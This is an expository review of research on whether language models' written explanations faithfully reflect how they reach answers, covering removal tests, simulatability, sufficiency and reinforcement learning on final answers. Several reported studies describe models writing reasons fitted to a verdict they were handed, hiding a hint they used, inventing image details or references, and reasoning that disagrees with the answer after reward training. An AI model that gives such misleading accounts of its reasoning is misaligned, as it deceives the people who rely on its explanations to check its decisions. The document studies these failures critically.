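Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested reason dependence on questions with known answers. They gave six models 150 multiple-choice questions from a collection based on the US medical licensing exam, for a total of 900 model-question pairs. Each model chose an answer, explained it and listed the clinical concepts behind it. The researchers then removed one cited concept at a time from the question and asked again:

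causal score = number of cited concepts whose removal changes the answer / number of cited concepts

One question described a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. GPT-4o-mini predicted low parathyroid hormone and cited five concepts. Omitting the facial features from the question did not change its answer, but omitting the heart defect did. Three of the five removals changed the answer, giving a causal score of 0.6.

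The researchers also ran each original question ten times at a temperature of 0.7 to measure answer agreement and explanation stability. They scored stability as the average similarity between the explanations, after a separate language model converted each one into a list of numbers. Concept overlap is the number of concepts two runs share, divided by the number that appear in either. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini reword each question three times to test whether the answers stayed the same.

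| Model | Accuracy | Answer agreement | Same answer after rewording | Explanation stability | Concept overlap | Causal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| MiniMax | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
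| OpenBioLLM | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.28 |

Bolla and colleagues report that only 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer when removed. (The causal scores in their table average 0.25, a small discrepancy that they don't explain.) The causal score averaged 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for wrong ones, and it was higher for wrong answers in all six models. It also tended to be lower when a model repeated its answer more often, with a correlation of −0.466 across the 900 pairs.

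Across the six models in the table, accuracy has a rank correlation of 0.81 with answer agreement but only 0.31 with explanation stability. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, had the least stable explanations but was the third most accurate model. Accuracy's correlation is 0.46 with concept overlap, −0.58 with the causal score and 0.99 with keeping the same answer after rewording. With six models, a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so only the correlation with keeping the same answer is significant, and that measure doesn't involve the explanations.

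The causal score gives a weak signal about whether a single answer is correct, and its direction is unexpected. An answer that depends on a cited concept is somewhat less likely to be correct. The models answered 716 of the 900 questions correctly, or 80%. When a tester removes one cited concept at random, the likelihood-ratio formula gives a 67% chance that the original answer was correct if the answer changes, and an 84% chance if it doesn't.

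The study also found that pairs of models gave the same answer to 81% of the questions, but the concepts they cited overlapped by only 8.8%. Bolla and colleagues conclude that models can agree on an answer for different reasons. But the overlap between two runs of the same model averages only 7%, so the measure probably counts different wordings of one concept as different concepts. Pawar and colleagues found that wording has a large effect. When models named factors in their own words, 93% of the entries in their adviser explanations changed from one run to the next, compared with 24% when they had to choose from a fixed list of names.

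### Why correct answers could have lower scores

Bolla and colleagues call the lower causal score of correct answers a "correctness paradox". They suggest that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and then justify them with plausible medical language. But the gap could also arise if the models' explanations were equally faithful for correct and wrong answers.

Easy questions often contain more evidence than the model needs. For example, a filter might label an email as phishing if it finds at least three pieces of evidence. An obvious phishing email has five, so removing any one doesn't change the label, and the causal score is 0. A borderline email has exactly three, so removing any one changes the label, and the score is 1. The scores differ even though the filter used all the evidence both times and could have listed all of it in its explanations.

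More generally, suppose the pieces of evidence have different weights, which add up to s, and the filter needs a total of at least t. Removing a piece with weight w changes the label only if

w > s − t.

The evidence exceeds the threshold by a margin of s − t. A causal score therefore depends on both how close the decision was and whether the model used the reasons it cited. Correct answers probably have larger margins on average, which would lower their scores.

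The results for easy and hard questions fit this explanation. MiniMax's causal score was 0.035 on questions that most of the models answered correctly and 0.382 on the hardest ones, though there were only 23 of those. Shortcuts could produce the same pattern, and so could knowledge from training, which stays in the model when a tester removes part of the question. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a model may still predict a text's sentiment after a tester removes every word that expresses it.

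Answers can also change by chance. In the clinical study, models gave their usual answer in about 88% of runs on average, so repeating an unchanged question would produce a different answer at least 12% of the time. Bolla and colleagues don't give the temperature for the removal test, but if it was the same as for the repeated runs, chance could account for about half of the average causal score. OpenBioLLM would change its answer on at least 27% of repeated queries, and its causal score was 0.28. Chance matters much less for MedGemma, which would change its answer on about 4% of repeated queries and had a causal score of 0.23.

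The results for the newborn question probably include such chance changes. Two of the concepts that counted as causal were DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and hypoparathyroidism. The printed case description mentions neither, because the model inferred both from it. Removing them should have left the description unchanged, yet the answer changed both times. The answer also changed after one of the three rewordings.

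A temperature of zero would not remove the problem entirely, because small changes in wording can also change an answer. Pawar and colleagues used a temperature of zero, and when they replaced risky passages with others of the same kind in one control test, the risk rating changed in about 31% of runs.

A simple calculation shows that chance could produce the whole gap between correct and wrong answers. Suppose that removing a concept has a real effect on 15% of answers, whether they are correct or wrong, and that 7% of correct answers and 29% of wrong ones change by chance. The causal scores would then be:

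correct answers: 1 − 0.85 × 0.93 = 0.21

wrong answers: 1 − 0.85 × 0.71 = 0.40

These match the published scores. The 7% and 29% are invented, but their weighted average across 716 correct and 184 wrong answers is 11.5%, close to the 12% calculated above. Chance would also help explain the negative correlation with answer agreement, because an unstable answer is more likely to change no matter what the tester removes.

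This doesn't prove that the paradox is an artefact. To test whether it is, researchers could repeat the unchanged question as often as they ask the altered ones, and compare how often the answer changes. They could also remove several concepts together, as Bolla and colleagues suggest for future work, so that one clue can't stand in for another.

Some existing results limit how much chance could explain. When MiniMax gave the same answer in all ten runs, its causal score was only 0.043. Chance changes should be rare for such stable answers, so hardly any single concept was decisive. But the score can't distinguish concepts the model ignored from concepts it used but didn't need.

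### Removing steps from the reasoning

Researchers have found a similar reversal when they remove steps from a model's reasoning instead of facts from the question. For *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts read more than 1,000 pieces of step-by-step reasoning by four models. They judged whether each was faithful by looking for signs such as skipped steps or a justification added after the answer. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, analysed 1,303 of these judgements:

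| | Faithful | Unfaithful | Share faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 682 | 107 | 86% |
| Wrong answers | 281 | 233 | 55% |

By this measure, answers were correct more often when the reasoning was faithful (71% of cases) than when it was not (31%), which is the reverse of the clinical result.

The benchmark also includes a score for how much the probability of the final answer changes, on average, when one reasoning step is removed. A larger change is supposed to indicate more faithful reasoning. But correct answers with faithful reasoning had the lowest average score, 0.230, while the other three groups averaged between 0.371 and 0.405. The score's AUROC for ranking faithful reasoning above unfaithful reasoning was 0.349, below the 0.5 expected by chance.

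Angdembay and colleagues think a model that has really solved a problem can work out a missing step again, so its answer hardly depends on any one step. The causal score has the same problem with redundant evidence.

The experts' judgements are also an imperfect standard. The experts could read only the text, and they probably knew which answers were correct, which may have made them more critical of the reasoning behind wrong ones. Angdembay and colleagues therefore ran a test that didn't rely on human judgement. They gave a model maths problems it had previously got wrong, along with a hint at the correct answer. They kept the cases in which the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint, and compared them with problems it had solved unaided.

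All the answers in this comparison were correct, but the step-removal score again tended to rank the reasoning in the wrong order. It rated reasoning that followed a hint as more faithful than unaided reasoning, with an AUROC of 0.389 for a Llama model and 0.251 for a Qwen model. The problems solved unaided were easier for the model, so this result is also consistent with the score measuring how easily a model can recover its answer.

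Bentham and Stringham (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, had raised a related doubt about comparisons between models. They took a measure of how much a model's answers depend on its written reasoning and corrected it for each model's preference for certain answer options. After the correction, less capable models appeared much less unfaithful, and the corrected measure was closely related to accuracy (R² = 0.74). Such a measure may largely reflect whether a model can answer without writing out its reasoning.

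### Predicting the model's other decisions

Removing one reason at a time can miss reasons that matter only in combination. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* instead tests whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases.

For example, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees this answer and the description of another patient who differs in one or two features. It predicts what the first model will answer for the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) measures the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

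NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) / (1 − accuracy without explanation)

Accuracy here means the share of the first model's answers that the predictor gets right. If the explanation raises accuracy from 75% to 84%, the NSG is 0.09 / 0.25, or 36%. An NSG of 100% means the explanation makes every prediction correct, and a negative value means it lowers accuracy.

The study covered 18 models, including versions of Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. It used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on health, business and ethics. Both cases in a pair came from the same dataset, which avoids the unnatural texts that deletion can create. The gains, averaged over five predictors, ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%.

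About nine-tenths of this gain didn't require any special knowledge of the model, though a model's own explanations were slightly more informative than another model's. When the researchers replaced a model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, the gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%.

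Some explanations were badly misleading. In roughly 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it made the car swerve.

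The researchers also estimated how much random variation in the models' answers limits the score. A predictor that always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have had an NSG of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for the explanations, so most of the shortfall was not due to random variation. The clinical study would have benefited from a similar estimate.

The NSG formula compares the predictions with the model's answers, not with the correct answers, so correctly predicting a mistake counts as a success. The phishing filter in the earlier example accepted 80 bank surveys because the sender's name matched the bank, and 60 of them were fake. A reader who knew this rule could have predicted all 80 labels, including the 60 wrong ones.

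Such an explanation can still help a reader who knows that a sender's name is easy to fake, because they can see where the filter will fail. But a high NSG on its own doesn't show whether the rule is a good one.

### Whether the explanation contains enough information

*What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, 2026) tests whether free-text explanations are sufficient, meaning they contain enough information to account for the model's answer. Its measure is called self-consistent sufficiency (SCSuff).

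In Nguyen and colleagues' procedure, the model first answers a question and explains its answer. It then uses the explanation to write other inputs to which the same explanation could apply, and answers those too. If the explanation is sufficient, the new answers should resemble the original one. For example, a model might label an email as phishing and explain that "it asks for a password". If it then writes ten emails that ask for a password and labels four of them legitimate, the explanation is incomplete.

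This is close to Dasgupta and colleagues' definition of consistency, but it works for free text because the model itself supplies the comparison cases.

The result depends on which cases the model supplies. Nguyen and colleagues prove that an explanation that doesn't always lead to the same output can be sufficient for one distribution of inputs and insufficient for another. Suppose the filter labels an email as phishing only if it asks for a password and comes from outside the company. In a mailbox where every password request comes from outside, "it asks for a password" is sufficient. It is no longer sufficient if the company's own IT department also sends password requests.

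Explanations were generally insufficient, even though the models had chosen the comparison cases themselves. Sufficiency scores were only weakly correlated with accuracy and model size. (The abstract of an earlier version, *Sufficiency is Relative*, described them as uncorrelated.) The weak correlation with accuracy is not surprising, because one sentence can fully explain a filter that relies on a single bad rule, while a more accurate filter may weigh dozens of clues that no short explanation could cover.

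### How the choice of test changes the verdict

Tests of necessity and sufficiency can lead to opposite conclusions about the same explanations. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove this for two common measures in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Comprehensiveness measures how far the label's probability falls when the tester removes the cited evidence, and a larger fall is better. Sufficiency, in their version, measures how far the probability falls when only the cited evidence remains, and a smaller fall is better.

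Here is an invented example. An email contains a suspicious link, a false sender's address and a request for a password, and a filter labels it phishing with these probabilities:

| Evidence in the email | Probability of "phishing" |
|---|---|
| Link, address and password request | 0.95 |
| Password request and either the link or the address | 0.90 |
| Link and address | 0.65 |
| Only the link or only the address | 0.60 |
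| Only the password request | 0.30 |

One explanation cites the link and another cites the password request. When the tester keeps only the cited evidence, the probability falls by 0.35 for the link and 0.65 for the password request, so the explanation that cites the link is better because its fall is smaller. When the tester removes the cited evidence instead, a larger fall is better, and the probability falls by 0.05 for the link and 0.30 for the password request. The explanation that cites the password request is therefore better on this test. Removing the link has little effect because the address gives the filter much the same information.

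Shanklin and colleagues examine eight such criteria and argue that none is the single correct measure of faithfulness. "Because of the link" could mean that the label would have been different without the link, or that the link was enough to justify the label. Which meaning to test depends on how people will use the explanation. For example, lenders in the United States must state the principal reasons when they refuse credit. This is partly to discourage discrimination, which requires the reasons to reflect the real basis of the decision. It is also to help applicants see where they fell short, which requires reasons they can compare with a successful application.

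Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, measured how often two tests of whether a model's stated reasons drive its decision disagree. One test has the model rewrite its explanation to support a different answer, and passes the original explanation if the model then switches to that answer. The other averages three scores, including one for whether the model notices that information is missing after important words are removed. The tests disagreed on about half of the explanations.

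Part of this disagreement comes from the pass marks. Dhaini and colleagues counted an explanation as faithful only if its averaged score was in the top quarter. If the rewriting test passed three-quarters of the explanations, the two tests would disagree on at least half of them, even if both ranked the explanations in the same order.

The choice of test also affected accuracy when the researchers used the explanations as examples in prompts. Llama-70B solved 55% of a set of school maths problems with randomly chosen examples, and at least 90% with the examples that scored highest on either test. Mistral-7B solved 49% with random examples, 43% with the examples that had the highest averaged scores, and 8% with those that scored highest on the rewriting test.

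## Why good explanations accompany wrong decisions, and poor ones right decisions

The quality of an explanation and the correctness of a decision usually go together, but there are two ways for them to come apart. Results from a licensing exam in traditional Chinese medicine give a count for each. Tseng, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of ChatGPT-4 on Taiwanese Traditional Chinese Medicine Licensing Examinations*, had GPT-4 answer 476 multiple-choice questions and explain every option. Doctors then worked out which option the explanations pointed to, without correcting any mistakes in them. Here an explanation is good if it led the doctors to the correct option:

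| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Good explanation | 140 | 46 |
| Poor explanation | 69 | 221 |

GPT-4's answer was correct in 75% of cases with a good explanation and 24% of cases with a poor one. The relation is strong, but on 115 questions (24%), GPT-4 gave a good explanation with a wrong answer or a poor explanation with a correct one. Some of these mismatches may only reflect variation between runs, because GPT-4 gave its answers and explanations in response to separate prompts.

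The count also depends on what "good" means. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, used a stricter standard. They collected 237 step-by-step solutions to very hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and looked for the first false step in each:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| No false step | 130 | 0 |
| At least one false step | 24 | 83 |

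A sound argument can't have a false conclusion, so an explanation for a wrong decision can't be sound. It can be good only in a weaker sense, such as being convincing, coherent or based on relevant evidence.

### Good explanation, wrong decision

One cause is that the model writes its reasons to fit a label it has already chosen. This is probably why so many explanations in Ye and Durrett's experiment supported the label but were false. To test how readily models produce reasons to fit a verdict, Yeadon and colleagues had seven models check the physics solutions for errors and gave them a reference answer that the prompt described as correct.

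The researchers replaced the correct reference answer with a wrong one for 50 solutions without errors. The share of solutions in which the models reported an error rose by 58 percentage points. In 165 of the 199 newly reported cases, the model marked a specific intermediate step as wrong, although the steps were sound.

The reverse also worked. When the researchers took 82 solutions with a wrong answer and presented that answer as correct, the models reported errors much less often. Without a reference answer, models had found the exact first error in 177 cases. With the false reference, the same models accepted the solution in 98 of those cases. Even Claude Fable 5, the best of the seven models without a reference answer, reported errors in 19% of the wrong solutions when given the false reference, down from 83% without one. This experiment differs slightly from predict-then-explain because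 the prompt supplied the verdict, rather than the model choosing it first.

In other cases the same misleading information affects both the reasoning and the answer. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate-level economics problems, with and without a short passage that seemed relevant but wasn't needed. Another language model graded the responses. These are the results when the prompt asked for an explanation:

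| | Without the passage | With the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct | 62.2% | 49.1% |
| Reasoning matches the worked solution | 57.9% | 45.9% |
| Answer follows from the reasoning | 85.9% | 84.6% |
| Stability of the answer over five runs (maximum 1) | 0.878 | 0.869 |

The passage made the reasoning and the answers worse by about the same amount, but label support and answer stability hardly changed. The models also rated the problems as easier when the passage was included.

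The table gives a lower limit for how often wrong answers followed from their reasoning. Even if every correct answer followed from its reasoning, at least 84.6 − 49.1 = 35.5% of the responses with the passage had wrong answers that did too, which is 70% of the wrong answers. Without the passage, at least 63% of the wrong answers followed from their reasoning.

A model can also find the right evidence and draw the wrong conclusion from it. Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, illustrate this with an invented comment that uses a swear word to praise a restaurant's barbecue. A moderation model removes the comment and explains that the word is a personal attack. Someone who sees only this explanation may well agree, but the mistake is obvious if the model has to quote the sentence as its evidence.

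GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro quoted their evidence before choosing a label, and the quotations were compared with passages that people had marked. The evidence F1 score combines the share of the quoted text that people had also marked (precision) with the share of the marked text that the model quoted (recall). Only GPT-4's scores are given here, because some of Gemini's F1 scores are higher than its precision and recall allow.

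| Dataset | Evidence F1, correct labels | Evidence F1, wrong labels | Number of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.71 | 0.59 | 41 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 0.76 | 0.11 | 50 |
| WikiAttack (personal attacks in comments) | 0.85 | 0.15 | 77 |
| Evidence Inference (comparisons of treatments) | 0.62 | 0.38 | 20 |
| HealthFC (health claims) | 0.37 | 0.29 | 55 |

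Label errors coincided with evidence errors on all five datasets, and Elbakian and Carton call the relation strong. But the two largest gaps, on WikiAttack and SciFact, are probably due in part to how the datasets are built. In WikiAttack, people marked passages only in comments that contained an attack, so if a model mistakes a harmless comment for an attack, everything it quotes counts as an evidence error. SciFact has a similar problem with claims that the document doesn't address. On the other three datasets, the gaps range from 0.08 to 0.24.

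Elbakian and Carton then sorted the label errors by cause. They checked whether the model had quoted most of the marked evidence, and whether it chose the correct label when they gave it that evidence. Adding up the counts for the two models gives:

| Dataset | Missed the evidence | Found it, but also quoted misleading text | Found it and misinterpreted it | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 11 | 14 | 32 | 21 |
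| SciFact | 14 | 54 | 13 | 17 |
| WikiAttack | 5 | 66 | 85 | 9 |
| Evidence Inference | 20 | 9 | 16 | 12 |
| HealthFC | 64 | 13 | 9 | 23 |

The main cause of errors depends on the task. MultiRC provides the best evidence for misinterpretation, which accounts for 32 of its 78 errors (41%). The WikiAttack figure is less reliable because harmless comments contain no marked evidence. The model apparently gets a perfect score for finding evidence in them, so wrongly flagging one as an attack can look like a misinterpretation. On HealthFC, most errors occurred because the model missed evidence that would have led it to the correct label.

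Sometimes the evidence reasonably supports more than one answer, so even a faithful, factual explanation can accompany a wrong one. In *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios*, the researchers considered most of Gemini 3 Pro's errors clinically reasonable, particularly on questions without answer options.

### Poor explanation, right decision

A model can reach the right answer by a shortcut that is missing from its explanation. If it tends to predict one class, as the Llama models in the phishing study did, it will be right about most members of that class regardless of its explanations.

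Models that answer questions about images provide clearer examples, because a tester can change or remove the image. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested medical models and found that 68% to 74% of their responses contained claims about what the image showed. In 61% of such responses from one model trained with reinforcement learning, the answer stayed the same whatever the image. *MIRAGE* (2026) left the image out, and leading models still described details such as number plates and expiry dates, and wrote fluent reasoning about the missing image. Such a model can still do well on a benchmark if the wording of the question reveals the answer.

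A model may also have learned a pattern that it can't put into words. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) tested this in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* with the ArticulateRules dataset. Each task shows the model short strings of words labelled "True" or "False" according to a simple rule, such as whether the string contains the word "lizard". The model then has to label a new string or state the rule. To check that a model had learned the rule, they also altered the strings, for example by misspelling the word the rule depends on.

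The first test covered the three rules that each model applied best. GPT-4 labelled every ordinary string correctly and stated the rule correctly 72% of the time. GPT-3 labelled about 90% of the altered strings correctly but stated the rule only 7% of the time.

The researchers then trained GPT-3 on the labelling task until it exceeded 90% accuracy on ten rules, for both ordinary and altered strings. In 200 attempts, it never stated the rule correctly. After further training on correct explanations of other rules, it still never stated seven of the ten rules, and it stated only one of them more than 15% of the time. When given two possible rules to choose from, it eventually did better than chance on nine of the ten, so it had some information about the rules that it couldn't express.

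GPT-4's extra training in following instructions may explain part of its lead over GPT-3. GPT-3 also may not have learned exactly the intended rules. When the researchers left strings with unusual formatting out of the training, GPT-3 exceeded 90% accuracy on such strings for only three of the ten rules. The pattern it had learned may have been more complicated than the rule it was supposed to state, in which case that rule would not have been a fully faithful explanation of its decisions.

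### How often experts find flaws behind correct answers

*Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports how physicians graded the reasons that GPT-4V, an early model that could process images, gave for its answers to a medical picture quiz. They found flaws in the reasons behind 35.5% of the correct answers. Most were mistakes in reading the image, which affected 27.2% of correct answers. Mistakes in reasoning affected 12.4%, and mistakes in medical knowledge 8.9%.

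A more recent model did much better on an exam for orthopaedic surgeons. Singh and Chandrasekhar (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, compared GPT-5's reasons for 44 correct answers with the official explanations, and 42 matched fully. These are the figures for the four studies in which people graded the reasons:

| Study | Models | Correct answers with flawed reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | GPT-4V | 35.5% |
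| Tseng and colleagues | GPT-4 | 69 of 209 (33%) |
| Singh and Chandrasekhar | GPT-5 | 2 of 44 (5%) |
| Yeadon and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 of 154 (16%) |

The newer models have lower rates, but the subjects and grading standards differ too much to establish a trend. With only 44 answers, the true rate for GPT-5 could be anywhere from about 1% to 15%. A single reviewer graded them. A match with the official explanation shows that GPT-5 could write the standard justification, but not that it used that reasoning to choose the answer. GPT-5 also gave a reference for each answer, but the reference was invented or didn't support the claim for 7 of the 44 correct answers and 22 of the 44 wrong ones.

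Yeadon and colleagues had physicists check most of the solutions and language models check all of them, and the lead author settled disagreements. They also recorded how much each error mattered. Of the 24 correct answers with a false step, eight had an error that the model made while exploring an idea or later repaired. Seven had an error in a side remark, and another seven had a calculation slip that didn't affect the conclusion. The argument itself failed in only two.

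In one of those two cases, the question asked in part whether the resonance frequency goes up or down when a violin has a mute on its bridge. The model answered "down" because the amplitude falls. The resonance frequency also falls, so the answer was right even though the explanation was about the wrong quantity.

The share of correct answers with flawed reasons is 16% if every false step counts and about 1% if only failures of the main argument count. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), annotators could ignore minor errors that didn't affect the answer, but they counted a solution as flawed if it skipped an essential step. Yeadon and colleagues did not count a missing justification as an error, so each standard is stricter than the other in one respect.

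An explanation can also get a low grade because it cites different evidence than the graders do. Elbakian and Carton examined 858 cases in which a model failed to quote most of the marked evidence. In 58% of them, the model chose the correct label both with that evidence in the document and after the researchers removed it. The rest of the text apparently contained enough evidence, and the model may have used that instead.

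Automatic grading tends to find more flaws. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of the correct answers from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but this range depends on an automatic score and a cut-off of 0.8. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) used a panel of models to look for defects in solutions to competition maths problems. Correct solutions averaged about one defect, including 0.17 rated fatal, while wrong solutions averaged 4.86, including 2.31 rated fatal. As in the physics study, serious errors are much more closely related to wrong answers than errors in general are.

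*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) found hardly any cases in which good reasoning accompanied a wrong diagnosis, or poor reasoning a right one. In 3,033 combinations of a patient and a model, the diagnosis and reasoning scores never differed by three points or more. The study concludes that this rules out superficial pattern matching, but it doesn't, because a model that recognises a disease from a superficial pattern can still write a textbook justification for it. The graders also compared the reasoning with an expert panel's, so a correct diagnosis made a high reasoning score easier to get.

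### When asking for an explanation changes the decision

As Ye and Durrett's results showed, a model may decide differently when it has to explain itself. Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, had four models classify images of objects, textures, flowers and pets after seeing a few labelled examples. They asked for increasingly formal explanations, from none at all to statements in description logic, a formal language whose statements a program can check. These are the shares of correct labels:

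| Required explanation | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 VL 8B | LLaMA 4 Scout | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 94.4% | 95.1% | 88.5% | 93.8% |
| Ordinary language | 97.2% | 94.1% | 92.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| List of visible features | 96.9% | 93.1% | 93.8% | 88.5% | 93.1% |
| If-then rules | 95.8% | 94.4% | 92.4% | 86.5% | 92.3% |
| Description logic | 96.2% | 92.4% | 83.0% | 88.9% | 90.1% |

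Average accuracy fell at every step, but Qwen accounts for more than four-fifths of the total fall. Without it, the average would have fallen only from 93.3% to 92.5%. Explaining in ordinary language barely reduced accuracy. The result shows that a strict format can overload a small model, but it is weak evidence that explaining is harder than predicting for models in general.

Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues also had GPT-5 Thinking Mini score nine qualities of each explanation and correlated the scores with whether the label was correct. The most consistent predictor was whether the explanation cited features that distinguish the chosen class from the others. Its correlation with correctness was 0.30 to 0.35 for the three less formal types of explanation and 0.21 for description logic. Logical coherence had a correlation of 0.36 for explanations in ordinary language but only 0.04 for description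 logic. The explanation's specificity and its coverage of the image were weaker predictors, with correlations of about 0.13 to 0.18.

These correlations may exaggerate what the explanations reveal, because the judge had access to the image, the possible classes and the chosen label. If the image showed that the model had named the wrong species of flower, the judge may have given the explanation a low score on how well it distinguished that species from others for that reason. Scoring the explanations without the image would be a better test.

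Explanations can also make decisions more accurate. In Akimitsu's study, adding the sentence "Provide a complete explanation" to the prompt raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points. Elbakian and Carton found that having GPT-4 quote evidence before answering raised its accuracy on Evidence Inference from 80.9% to 88.8%, though it made little difference or slightly lowered accuracy on some other datasets. Writing out the steps can help a model solve an economics problem that takes several of them, but is less useful for recognising a flower.

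A small change in the prompt can also affect a single decision. In *Evaluation of GPT-5 for Esophageal Cancer Staging*, GPT-5 correctly detected that a cancer had spread to a lymph node in the chest. When the researchers repeated the request and asked for its reasoning, it missed the lymph node. This could have been chance, but the explanation can't account for the original diagnosis. In another of the three cases they examined, GPT-5 gave the correct stage but based it partly on a lymph node metastasis in the abdomen that wasn't there.

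### Which causes a consistency check can detect

The four kinds of consistency should detect different causes. The expectations in the table are based on how each check works, not on measured results.

| Cause | Label support | Attribution agreement | Explanation stability | Reason dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons written to fit the label | misses it | may detect it | may detect it | may detect it |
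| Misleading information behind both reasons and label | misses it | misses it | misses it | misses it |
| Right evidence, wrong conclusion | may detect it | misses it | misses it | misses it |
| Shortcut that the explanation doesn't mention | misses it | may detect it | misses it | may detect it |

Errors caused by misleading information are the hardest to detect. If a model relies on an irrelevant passage in an economics problem and cites it, the answer follows from the stated reasons, the answer and the explanation depend on the same words, and removing the passage changes the answer. The explanation can pass every consistency check because it accurately describes the model's faulty reasoning. Finding the mistake requires a reference outside the explanation, such as a worked solution.

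When a model misinterprets evidence, label support helps only if the explanation keeps the evidence separate from the conclusion. In the barbecue example, the claim "the word is a personal attack" supports removing the comment, but the quoted sentence doesn't. The easiest way to find a rule that the model can't state correctly is to apply the stated rule to many other inputs, much as Nguyen and colleagues did.

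A check that detects a shortcut or a slip behind a correct answer has worked as intended, but it gives a false alarm to anyone using it to find wrong decisions. A perfect detector of poor explanations would flag 107 of the physics solutions, but 24 of those have the correct answer. On the Chinese medicine exam, it would flag 290 answers, including 69 correct ones, and miss the 46 wrong answers with good explanations.

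## How training for accuracy or for consistency changes the relation

Developers often use reinforcement learning to make models better at reasoning. This can make a model more accurate while its reasoning agrees less often with its answers. Training that rewards consistency can restore the agreement, but the agreement may then be a less reliable sign that an answer is correct.

### Rewarding only the final answer

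In the simplest form of this training, the model writes several responses to the same question, and a program gives each response a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A widely used method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) then compares each response with the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

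If three of six responses are correct, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct responses have an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones −1. Training makes the text of responses with a positive advantage more likely and the text of those with a negative advantage less likely.

The reasoning doesn't affect the reward. Suppose the correct answer is B. A response whose reasoning supports C but whose final answer is B has the same advantage as one whose reasoning and answer are both B, so training reinforces both lines of reasoning. A response whose reasoning supports B but whose final answer is C has a negative advantage, so its sound reasoning becomes less likely. Training still rewards good reasoning indirectly when the model needs it to find the answer. But on a question with four options, a random guess gets the full reward a quarter of the time.

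Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, counted such mismatches in Video-R1-7B, a model trained with a version of GRPO to answer questions about videos. On the MMVU benchmark, 18.4% of its responses combined correct reasoning with a wrong answer, and 2.5% combined flawed reasoning with a correct answer.

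The model's overall accuracy on MMVU was 62.9%. If all these figures cover the same questions, only 12% of the mismatched answers were correct (2.5 / 20.9), compared with 76% of the others (60.4 / 79.1). Using a mismatch to predict a wrong answer would then give an AUROC of about 0.73, much better than the 0.55 calculated earlier for Llama-4-Scout. When the reasoning and the answer disagreed, the reasoning was right far more often. Cao and colleagues found the reverse in their image models, so there is no general rule about which to believe.

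### Testing the reasoning with shuffled options

Huang and colleagues used two tests of consistency. In the first, GPT-4o-mini judges whether the final answer agrees with the reasoning. In the second, a program shuffles the answer options, gives the model its own earlier reasoning and prompts it to answer again. The response passes if the model chooses the same option as before, even if its letter has changed.

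The researchers took a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that had learned from examples of written reasoning and trained it on 9,200 questions, once with ordinary GRPO and once with their method, ACRE (Answer-Consistent Reinforcement Learning). MathVista contains maths problems with images.

| Model | MathVista: accuracy | MathVista: judged agreement | MMVU: accuracy | MMVU: judged agreement | MMVU: same answer after shuffling |
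|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 68.0% | 85.2% | 61.3% | 82.3% | 31.4% |
| GRPO | 70.4% | 81.3% | 60.8% | 79.7% | 49.8% |
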